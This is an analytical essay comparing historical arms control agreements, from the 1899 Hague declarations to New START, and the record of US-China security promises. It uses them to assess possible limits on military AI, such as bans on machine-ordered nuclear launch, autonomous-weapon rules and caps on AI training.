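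An unverified ban on autonomous weapons in wartime would be much riskier. Each military would have a strong reason to cheat, and cheating through software would be easy to hide. If the United States obeyed the ban and China did not, American commanders might find out only on the first day of a war over Taiwan, too late to build the autonomous drones their country had given up.

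## What past arms agreements between rivals show

Rivals have often limited each other's weapons without being able to inspect them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 percent had no oversight of any kind. Some agreements lasted for decades without inspectors, while others collapsed despite elaborate inspections. Six arrangements made between 1899 and 1987 help explain why some lasted and others didn't, and each resembles a proposal for military AI.

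### The Hague declarations of 1899

Tsar Nicholas II called the 1899 peace conference in The Hague partly because Russia could not afford to match its rivals' new artillery. The governments there adopted three declarations on weapons that were new or did not yet exist. They banned bullets that expand in the body and projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, and for five years they banned dropping projectiles from balloons. The governments gave up little by agreeing, because no army depended on the weapons. The declarations provided for no inspections, and a signatory that broke its word had little to fear except retaliation.

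The gas ban failed within a year of the outbreak of World War I (Scharre and Lamberth 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*). French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired 3,000 projectiles filled with a chemical irritant at British troops in October and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January. None of these attacks had any effect. On April 22, 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines, where it killed or injured 6,000 men. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectile. Britain released chlorine gas a few months later.

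Germany had also feared that France would use poison gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell, and without inspections Germany had no good way to check whether this was true.

Of the three declarations, only the one on expanding bullets has held. The gas declaration covered only one method of delivery, and Germany used another. A ban on drones that attack "without human approval" could leave a similar gap if it let one soldier approve a thousand attacks in advance. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on a new technology should describe what the weapon is intended to do, because negotiators cannot predict the technical details. A rule that no machine may order a nuclear launch would still make sense after twenty years of new software, but a rule against particular kinds of AI model probably would not.

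### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. The next year in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their fleets of large warships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortified bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew how far Japan would give way.

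The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections. A navy can hardly hide a battleship under construction, but outsiders have more trouble judging its exact weight. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British dockyard found that it was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. Japan also understated the size of several cruisers. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build those instead of battleships until a second treaty limited them in 1930.

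*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the exit clause of the Washington Naval Treaty as a possible model. The clause let a country leave after about 14 years if it gave two years' notice, and the country didn't have to state a reason. Japan, which had long resented its tonnage ratio, gave notice in December 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship almost twice the permitted size. Japan had cheated on its cruisers while the treaty was in force, but it left lawfully before building its largest ships.

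A cap on numbers works best for objects that are large, expensive and slow to build, a description that fits AI data centers much better than drones. The harder problem is setting the ratio between the two countries. Beijing would see a cap on computing power that preserved the American lead much as Tokyo saw the 5 to 3 naval ratio. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes research suggesting that the Soviet Union had a similar reason for rejecting the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Moscow thought the plan would make American nuclear dominance permanent. An equal cap would avoid that objection but require the United States to give up its lead.

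Dodge and Hochberg prefer to cite the Versailles Treaty of 1919, which Germany violated almost from the start. The comparison is weaker because the victors imposed the treaty's arms limits on one defeated country. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, and the Allies knew about many of the violations but did little. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build more warships than Versailles allowed. Better inspections would not have helped, because the Allied governments were unwilling to act on what they already knew.

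### SALT and the ABM Treaty of 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not count warheads, and that was their greatest failure. But before Trump's May 2026 trip to Beijing, the commentator Mike Lyons called for "SALT for the algorithm age" in RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). He wanted Trump to put the promise of human control over nuclear weapons in writing and verify it with the rigor "once used for warhead counts".

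The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defense sites, later reduced to one. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based launchers, with about 1,600 to 1,054. Each government expected the other to respond to missile defenses by building more missiles, so a race in defenses would have cost both a great deal of money without making either safer.

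The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's silos and launchers, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them. Scher and colleagues include a similar promise in their draft agreement on advanced AI.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In 1968 the United States first tested a missile that could send several warheads to separate targets, and in 1970 it began deploying such missiles. That spring the negotiators briefly discussed a ban. The Americans proposed to ban both testing and deployment, but insisted on inspections in the Soviet Union that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them catch up. Neither proposal was adopted.

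The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled over the 1970s, although the number of launchers barely changed. The new missiles made a first strike more tempting, since one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

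The SALT II treaty of 1979 partly solved this problem by counting every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if either country had tested that type with them. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush, after giving six months' notice, withdrew to build defenses against countries such as North Korea.

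Better algorithms would let the same number of chips produce a much stronger model, which could undermine a limit on AI chips just as multiple warheads undermined the limit on launchers. The SALT II counting rule could also be adapted to drones. If one country saw one of the other's drones attack without a person's approval, every drone of that type would count as autonomous, even if its software later changed. A government could still avoid the rule by testing in secret, which is far easier with a drone than with a long-range missile.

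The episode also shows that the chance for an agreement can pass quickly. A ban on testing was easiest to verify and accept before the first successful test. By 1970 American commanders had a lead they did not want to lose, and many commanders in both countries now feel the same way about autonomous drones.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. Nixon had already renounced them in 1969. They were poor weapons for a nuclear power because they act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. The nuclear powers also had an interest in keeping a cheap means of mass killing away from everyone else. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

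The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the program from scientists who defected, starting in 1989. One of them, Ken Alibek, said the people who ran it had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty's lack of inspections may therefore have encouraged the violation as well as concealed it.

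The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force without inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. Wan and colleagues warn that governments could likewise sign treaties on military AI and report on their own compliance with nobody checking. The two cases are closely alike because a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much of the same equipment, and a developer can adapt a logistics model to choose targets.

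The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, the largest known violation of an arms treaty, did the United States little military harm. The United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it did not need germ weapons of its own. It could not rely on nuclear threats in the same way against a secret fleet of autonomous drones, because few people would believe an American president would start a nuclear war over drones.

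### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Neither navy wanted a war to start this way, and they agreed on rules for such encounters in the same week as the SALT agreements.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated how the two navies behaved around each other without limiting any weapon. Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, signal what they were about to do, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at one another. The navies also had to warn of dangerous exercises. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, in part because it would have made Soviet ships harder to watch.

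Compliance with the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was easy to observe, because each crew could see and photograph what the other did. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, even during the Soviet war in Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Serious incidents became less frequent, and the agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

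The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked less well when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed, and the Soviets meant to push them out. The United States and China have the same kind of dispute in the South China Sea, so rules for uncrewed ships would prevent accidents there but not deliberate collisions.

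The agreement on autonomous incidents that Scharre and Horowitz proposed follows this model, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests building such an agreement on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. The annual review might be more useful with uncrewed ships. In the 1970s, an admiral who accepted a complaint had to change the habits of hundreds of captains. With uncrewed ships, a navy could correct a software fault on every vessel at once, although a bad update would spread just as quickly.

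### The INF Treaty of 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 with American cruise missiles and the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Each side now had a weapon that badly frightened the other. After seven years of negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

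The treaty banned conventional missiles in this range as well, because an inspector can recognize a missile much more easily than the type of warhead inside. Inspectors checked each country's list of missiles, watched their destruction and visited former bases at short notice. Some American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah.

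Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. By then neither government had the right to inspect the disputed systems. The Trump administration withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile. American officials also pointed to China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

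Scharre and Lamberth apply the same method to AI. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including remote-controlled ones, so that inspectors would not need to examine any software. But both armies would lose a weapon that has dominated the war in Ukraine, so they would almost certainly refuse. They would give up far less by banning nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers.

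The INF Treaty also offers some support for McGuire's plan to pressure China before negotiating, since Moscow gave up its intermediate-range missiles only after NATO had deployed its own. But Washington gave up all its missiles of the same class in return, a much larger concession than the modest limits on American AI that McGuire has in mind.

### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better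 agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks should be reduced and that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Blinova's summary of the agreement mentions no limits on weapons.

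Wan and colleagues count 17 agreements with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s, and two from the 2010s, one of which was New START. They conclude that such agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. The Cold War cases support the claim about vulnerability better than the one about trust. Nixon, for example, ordered the mining of harbors in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he signed the SALT agreements in Moscow.

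Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo argue in Asia Times that Cold War stability depended on roughly equal arsenals, mutual assured destruction and verification. China's arsenal is much smaller than America's, though still growing, and China has no experience of letting American inspectors count its missiles, so verification of an AI treaty would have to start from almost nothing. Plesch and Galileo say the two countries also lack mutual assured destruction, which is slightly overstated, because China could already destroy American cities in retaliation.

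### What makes arms control succeed

Scharre and Lamberth compared dozens of attempts at arms control, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They argue that success depends on whether governments want a limit and whether they can make it work. Governments weigh a weapon's military value, which matters most, against how horrible or destabilizing it seems. A limit is more likely to work if it draws a clear line, armies can obey it in practice, rivals can see whether others are obeying, and only a few countries have to agree.

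Scharre and Lamberth do not score particular uses of AI. The table applies their criteria to six possible restrictions.

| Restriction | Costs little military value | Prevents something feared | Clear line | Armies could obey it | Rivals could check it | Few countries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear launch by machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human approval for any shot in peacetime | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
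| No intrusion into nuclear command networks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Cap on training the largest models | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for now |
| No autonomous weapons in war | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Limits on decision-support systems | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

The history of submarine warfare shows why it matters whether militaries can obey a rule. Before World War I, maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to attack submarines in these ways. Germany followed the rules at first, with lapses, but abandoned them in 1917. Governments reaffirmed the rules in the 1930s, yet the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of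 the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule requiring drones to wait for approval would cause much the same problem when their radio links were jammed.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status "seems to have little to no bearing on its success". Germany broke a binding declaration on gas, while governments have largely kept to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement to control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. The superpowers also avoided a race in anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s without any agreement. Fear that the other side will respond in kind does more than law to keep governments to their word. The comparison is slightly biased against treaties, because governments tend to use them for the hardest cases, but it still suggests that advocates should care more about an agreement's terms than about whether it is binding.

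Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons:

- **Norms** that institutions support can slow the spread of a weapon. For AI, only the norm against letting machines launch nuclear weapons is strong enough for Washington and Beijing to have endorsed it together.
- **Communities of experts** can get arms control started. AI has many such experts, but McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that they are more closely tied to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments.
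- **"Normal accidents"** will remain likely in many military uses of AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow used this term for failures that arise from the way the parts of a complex system interact, even if nobody makes a gross error. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

The lesson about accidents raises a problem that the other criteria miss. A government could keep a promise of human control and still fail to prevent accidental harm. On February 28, 2026, an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation, which found that a likely cause was old data, processed by the Maven targeting system, that classified the building as part of a military compound. They think the people involved had in effect deferred to the software.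 If so, requiring human approval for each strike would not have saved the school, but requiring a recent check of the target might have.

### Did the successful bans cover only useless weapons?

Skeptics say that rivals ban only what they do not need, and Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but countries keep them because they are so powerful. Gas killed about 90,000 people in World War I, less than 1 percent of the dead. In World War II the major powers stockpiled gas but hardly used it against enemies who could retaliate, because using it would have increased the suffering without deciding any battles.

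Arms agreements have restricted several useful weapons. Gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Police prefer expanding bullets because they stop a person more reliably. Navies considered the battleship their most important weapon in 1922, and the Pershing II worried Soviet leaders because it was effective.

The agreements that limited the most valuable weapons required only a few countries to agree. Each country gave up something comparable or at least kept a fixed share, and the limits applied in peacetime, when the other side could count the weapons. Even under these conditions, most of the agreements only reduced or capped a capability. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, kept thousands of other nuclear weapons after the INF Treaty. These precedents therefore give little support to a complete ban on autonomous weapons that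 the US and Chinese militaries consider decisive, but they do not rule out limits on where such weapons are based or how many each country has.

### Private companies and civilian markets

Another objection is that nuclear treaties are a poor guide because governments developed nuclear weapons, while companies are developing AI and selling it to civilians. Fujimoto and Benz list this among the main differences between the two technologies, along with AI's digital form and rapid progress. McNamara adds that Cold War military inventions were often adapted for civilian use later, whereas the US military now depends far more on civilian innovation.

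Poison gas is a better comparison on this point than nuclear weapons. Germany could attack with chlorine at Ypres because its private chemical companies, which dominated the world dye market, already made it in bulk. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with the same problem by sending international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Baker and colleagues note that no country has ever used its right under the convention to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but the convention still shows that governments can accept inspections of private industry to control a weapon.

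Governments did not have to ban chemistry to ban poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a hypothetical pledge in the 1890s to fight without industrial technology, which nobody could have kept or even defined. Governments instead tried to limit particular products of industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets, with mixed results.

Private companies' role in developing AI complicates some restrictions much more than others. Companies may write a drone's software, but the armed forces decide whether the drone may fire without approval, so a limit on use would bind only the government. A cap on training would bind the companies directly and affect their civilian customers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects AI treaties, like nuclear ones, to face the difficulty of restricting both governments and companies,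 but thinks governments are less willing to pay for verification while AI security is a low priority.

The fast pace of commercial AI is a harder problem. Negotiators needed more than two years for the first SALT agreements and seven for the INF Treaty, and AI companies would replace their models many times in seven years. Once a company has released a model that anyone can download, no government can recall it. Hatz reports that researchers have found no direct nuclear parallel to this. A treaty that set specific technical limits would need a standing body to revise them, much as the two navies reviewed their rules every year.

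### Which precedent fits which restriction

A short ban without inspections, like the Biological Weapons Convention, would suit nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union secretly violated that convention, but cheating is less of a concern here because a country that secretly let a machine launch its missiles would mainly endanger itself. The ban should be as simple as the Hague rule on bullets and should cover any device that can order a launch, to avoid a loophole like the one Germany used when it released poison gas from canisters instead of projectiles.

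The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the obvious model for encounters between autonomous ships or aircraft. A similar agreement would not require either side to trust the other's software, and the two navies could test it within months.

None of the six agreements is a good precedent for limiting autonomous weapons in war. The INF Treaty's method of banning everything that looks alike could work for nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles, which neither country seems to want. For ordinary drones, the precedents support at most a cap like the Washington Naval Treaty's. It would cover the larger, more expensive types, which satellites could count at their bases, but not small drones.

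Cyber operations against nuclear command networks resemble the interference with satellites that the SALT agreements prohibited. The superpowers left each other's satellites alone because each was safer if its rival could see clearly. The same reasoning applies to the networks that warn a government of an attack, though spying on a network is much easier to hide than destroying a satellite.

A cap on AI training would face both the Washington treaty's dispute over ratios and SALT's problem of hidden improvements. The two countries would need a formula that China did not regard as permanent inferiority, and they would have to lower the cap regularly as algorithms improved.

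None of these agreements covered anything like decision-support systems. Past treaties limited weapons, where they were deployed, or how armed forces behaved, but didn't try to regulate how carefully an officer considers an attack before approving it.

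## How earlier US-China security promises have held

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral arms control treaty, so the closest evidence of how they would treat one is their record on smaller promises made since the 1990s. Skeptics of a deal on AI cite the promises China broke. Stokes and Remler, who want talks on military AI, also concede in their CNAS proposal that Beijing has a "poor record" on such commitments, citing the 2015 agreement on cyber theft. The full record is more mixed, and Beijing has its own complaints about Washington.

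### A maritime agreement without rules

In October 1994, the American aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and a Chinese nuclear submarine confronted each other for three days in the Yellow Sea. China then warned that its forces would shoot to kill if such an encounter happened again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Encounters Routine for U.S. Patrol Missions*. The incident led to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998.

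The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings when both sides want them. It has no rules on how ships or aircraft should behave, and either side can leave on three months' notice. American officers hoped to use the meetings to work out procedures for avoiding collisions, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader disputes, according to *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012), a study from the Pentagon's National Defense University.

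On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3's 24 crew members made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew many senior Chinese officers, but for hours none of them would take his calls.

The two presidents also had a direct line from May 1998, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). It was little help in May 1999, when an American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. After the 2001 collision, the two militaries held a special meeting under the maritime agreement, but only five months later, and most other military contacts stopped for more than a year.

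Better rules might not have prevented the collision. China regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as illegal and hostile, while the United States regards it as lawful and routine. Redden and Saunders call China's behavior "selective noncompliance", meaning that Chinese pilots usually flew safely but sometimes took risks on purpose to make the American missions more difficult. In 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the US survey ship Impeccable, and a crewman on one tried to snag its towed sonar with a grappling hook. Uncrewed aircraft and ships could make such deliberate risk-taking more tempting, because neither side would be endangering its own people.

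### Promises about missiles

In June 1998, Clinton and Jiang promised not to aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reports that Washington had wanted this pledge the year before, but China insisted on pairing it with a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China then dropped the condition, and the United States conceded nothing on first use.

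Clinton said the pledge "would completely eliminate" the chance of an accidental launch (Diamond, *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*). Critics replied that nobody could verify it and that either side could retarget its missiles within minutes. Neither government has withdrawn the promise, and both repeated it in a joint statement of the five recognized nuclear powers in January 2022. But it has never required either military to give anything up, so its survival is weak evidence that they would keep a more demanding one. The same caution applies to the Lima statement on human control.

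China's promises on missile exports led it to give up some sales. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China for selling parts of the M-11 missile to Pakistan. A year later Beijing promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting countries, so that Washington would lift the sanctions. According to Diamond, American officials later acknowledged that China had stopped selling complete missiles and major subsystems, but it kept selling components, notably to Pakistan and Iran.

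In 1997 China also promised in writing to end its cooperation with Iran's civilian nuclear program. In return, the United States put into effect a long-delayed nuclear trade agreement with China. The CIA later reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. China gained something definite from both bargains and complied best with the clearest terms.

### The 2014 rules for ships and aircraft

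In August 2014 a Chinese fighter came within about 30 feet of an American P-8 patrol plane. Officers from both countries then held five weeklong meetings in eight weeks, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, and in November the defense ministers signed two memoranda of understanding.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) sets rules for encounters between the two militaries, drawing on existing international codes for avoiding collisions. The two sides added rules for aircraft in September 2015. The rules are not binding, and the air rules apply only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", according to The Diplomat (2015). A pilot with orders to drive off a spy plane could easily claim that exception.

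The other memorandum concerns advance notice of major military activities. The two sides put off agreeing on notice of missile launches, according to an article posted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that American and Chinese experts were still suggesting such notice more than ten years later, at an unofficial dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025. China did warn Washington before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it was under no standing obligation to do so.

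Compliance with the air rules has varied greatly. In October 2023 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's top official for Asia, said there had been more than 180 risky Chinese maneuvers against American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. That was more than in the entire previous decade. The Pentagon later found that such intercepts had declined since late 2023, according to *China's air and maritime coercion*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

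These figures are American and depend on what the Pentagon considers risky. But the same rules were in force while the figures rose and fell, so something else must explain the change. The most likely cause of the improvement is political, as Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks when they met in California in November 2023.

### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for economic gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

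The most detailed count of what happened next is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. The company followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. According to Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart, the groups were inside 60 to 70 networks each month in 2014, but fewer than 10 from the autumn of 2015. Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that the drop was 90 percent in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its word.

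But the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. One group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal them. Stealing them would break the pledge only if it was done for commercial gain, and the files could help either a Chinese company or the Chinese military.

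Several explanations for the decline compete:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against hackers, and just before Xi's visit the press reported that officials were preparing to use them. Some members of the Obama administration credited this pressure, according to MIT Technology Review.
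- **Reforms in China.** Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. That would have reduced hacking even without American pressure.
- **Better concealment.** FireEye could see only what its customers and investigators found. Hackers who became more careful would have looked like hackers who had stopped.

FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, and treated the pledge as one event in a longer change. The dates support that view, because the decline began before the pledge, though the pledge may have prolonged it.

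The 2015 US-China agreement against hacking companies for commercial gain did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the agreement, and the US Trade Representative reported that the theft had continued. The next month, the Justice Department indicted two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, alleging that their group had hacked more than 45 technology companies and agencies, along with firms that manage other companies' computers. In 2020 prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, who had allegedly looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies developing COVID-19 vaccines. China denied the accusations.

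The hacking may have returned because the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on China in 2018, which left Beijing with less reason to hold back to avoid sanctions. But according to the December 2018 indictment, the campaign against computer service firms began around 2014 and continued through the supposed lull. Some of the hacking had therefore probably never stopped, and had instead moved from the military to a more skillful intelligence service. The ministerial talks, last held in October 2017, offered no remedy.

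### Talks cut off and calls refused

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island and canceling talks between regional commanders, talks on defense policy, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. The maritime meetings were a channel for preventing accidents, and China canceled them when the risk of an accident was rising.

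In February 2023, right after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused and later said that the shootdown had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The hotline that the two defense ministries had agreed on in 2008 was working, but neither side was obliged to answer it.

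Pelosi's visit does not explain all the silence. In October 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, said he had been asking for two and a half years to speak with the Chinese commanders responsible for Taiwan and the South China Sea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His requests began more than a year before the trip. The surge in risky intercepts also began before it, in the autumn of 2021.

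US and Chinese officials held their first nuclear arms control talks in nearly five years on November 6, 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, before a second round had taken place. Beijing gave up little by doing so, because it had shown no interest in the risk-reduction measures that Washington proposed. Yet Xi endorsed the Lima statement four months later, so a dispute that halts talks between officials does not necessarily prevent the two presidents from making a commitment.

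Military contacts have since recovered. The two militaries held a fourth round of crisis communication talks in Washington on November 2–3, 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They reviewed the 2014 rules in Shanghai on November 18–20, at a meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The 1998 agreement has remained in place through the 2001 collision, the 2022 cancellation and five American presidencies.

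### What Beijing holds against Washington

China's oldest complaint is about the joint communiqué of August 1982, in which the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, and large sales have continued. American officials say the promise always depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement with Taiwan. President Ronald Reagan wrote that condition into a private memo, but the communiqué states it less plainly. The two governments have argued ever since about what they agreed to, and a treaty on military AI could lead to a similar dispute if it left "human control" undefined.

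Washington also suspended military contacts in 1989 to punish Beijing for the killings around Tiananmen Square, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. In 2018 it imposed sanctions on General Li Shangfu for buying Russian weapons, and it kept them in place after he became defense minister in 2023. China cited the sanctions when it refused a meeting between Li and US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin that June.

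Chinese officials also point to agreements that the United States abandoned. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump left in 2018 although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. In October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi, Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume. A few months later the United States accused China of testing in secret. China denied it, and the organization that monitors nuclear tests could not confirm the accusation, according to Chatham House.

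These complaints give Chinese officials reason to expect that one president's promise may not bind the next, even though most of them do not show that the United States broke a rule on military conduct it had agreed with China.

### Which promises lasted

| Promise | Specific terms | Rival could see compliance | Threat behind it | Exposed to disputes over Taiwan | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
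| Missile exports, 1994 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Kept for whole missiles, not for parts |
| Maritime talks, 1998 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Interrupted, but still meeting |
| No nuclear targeting, 1998 | Yes | No | No | No | Never withdrawn, impossible to check |
| Rules for encounters, 2014 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | No | Yes | Worse from 2021, better from late 2023 |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Partly | Partly | Yes, at first | No | Hacking fell, then returned |
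| Nuclear talks, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes | One round |

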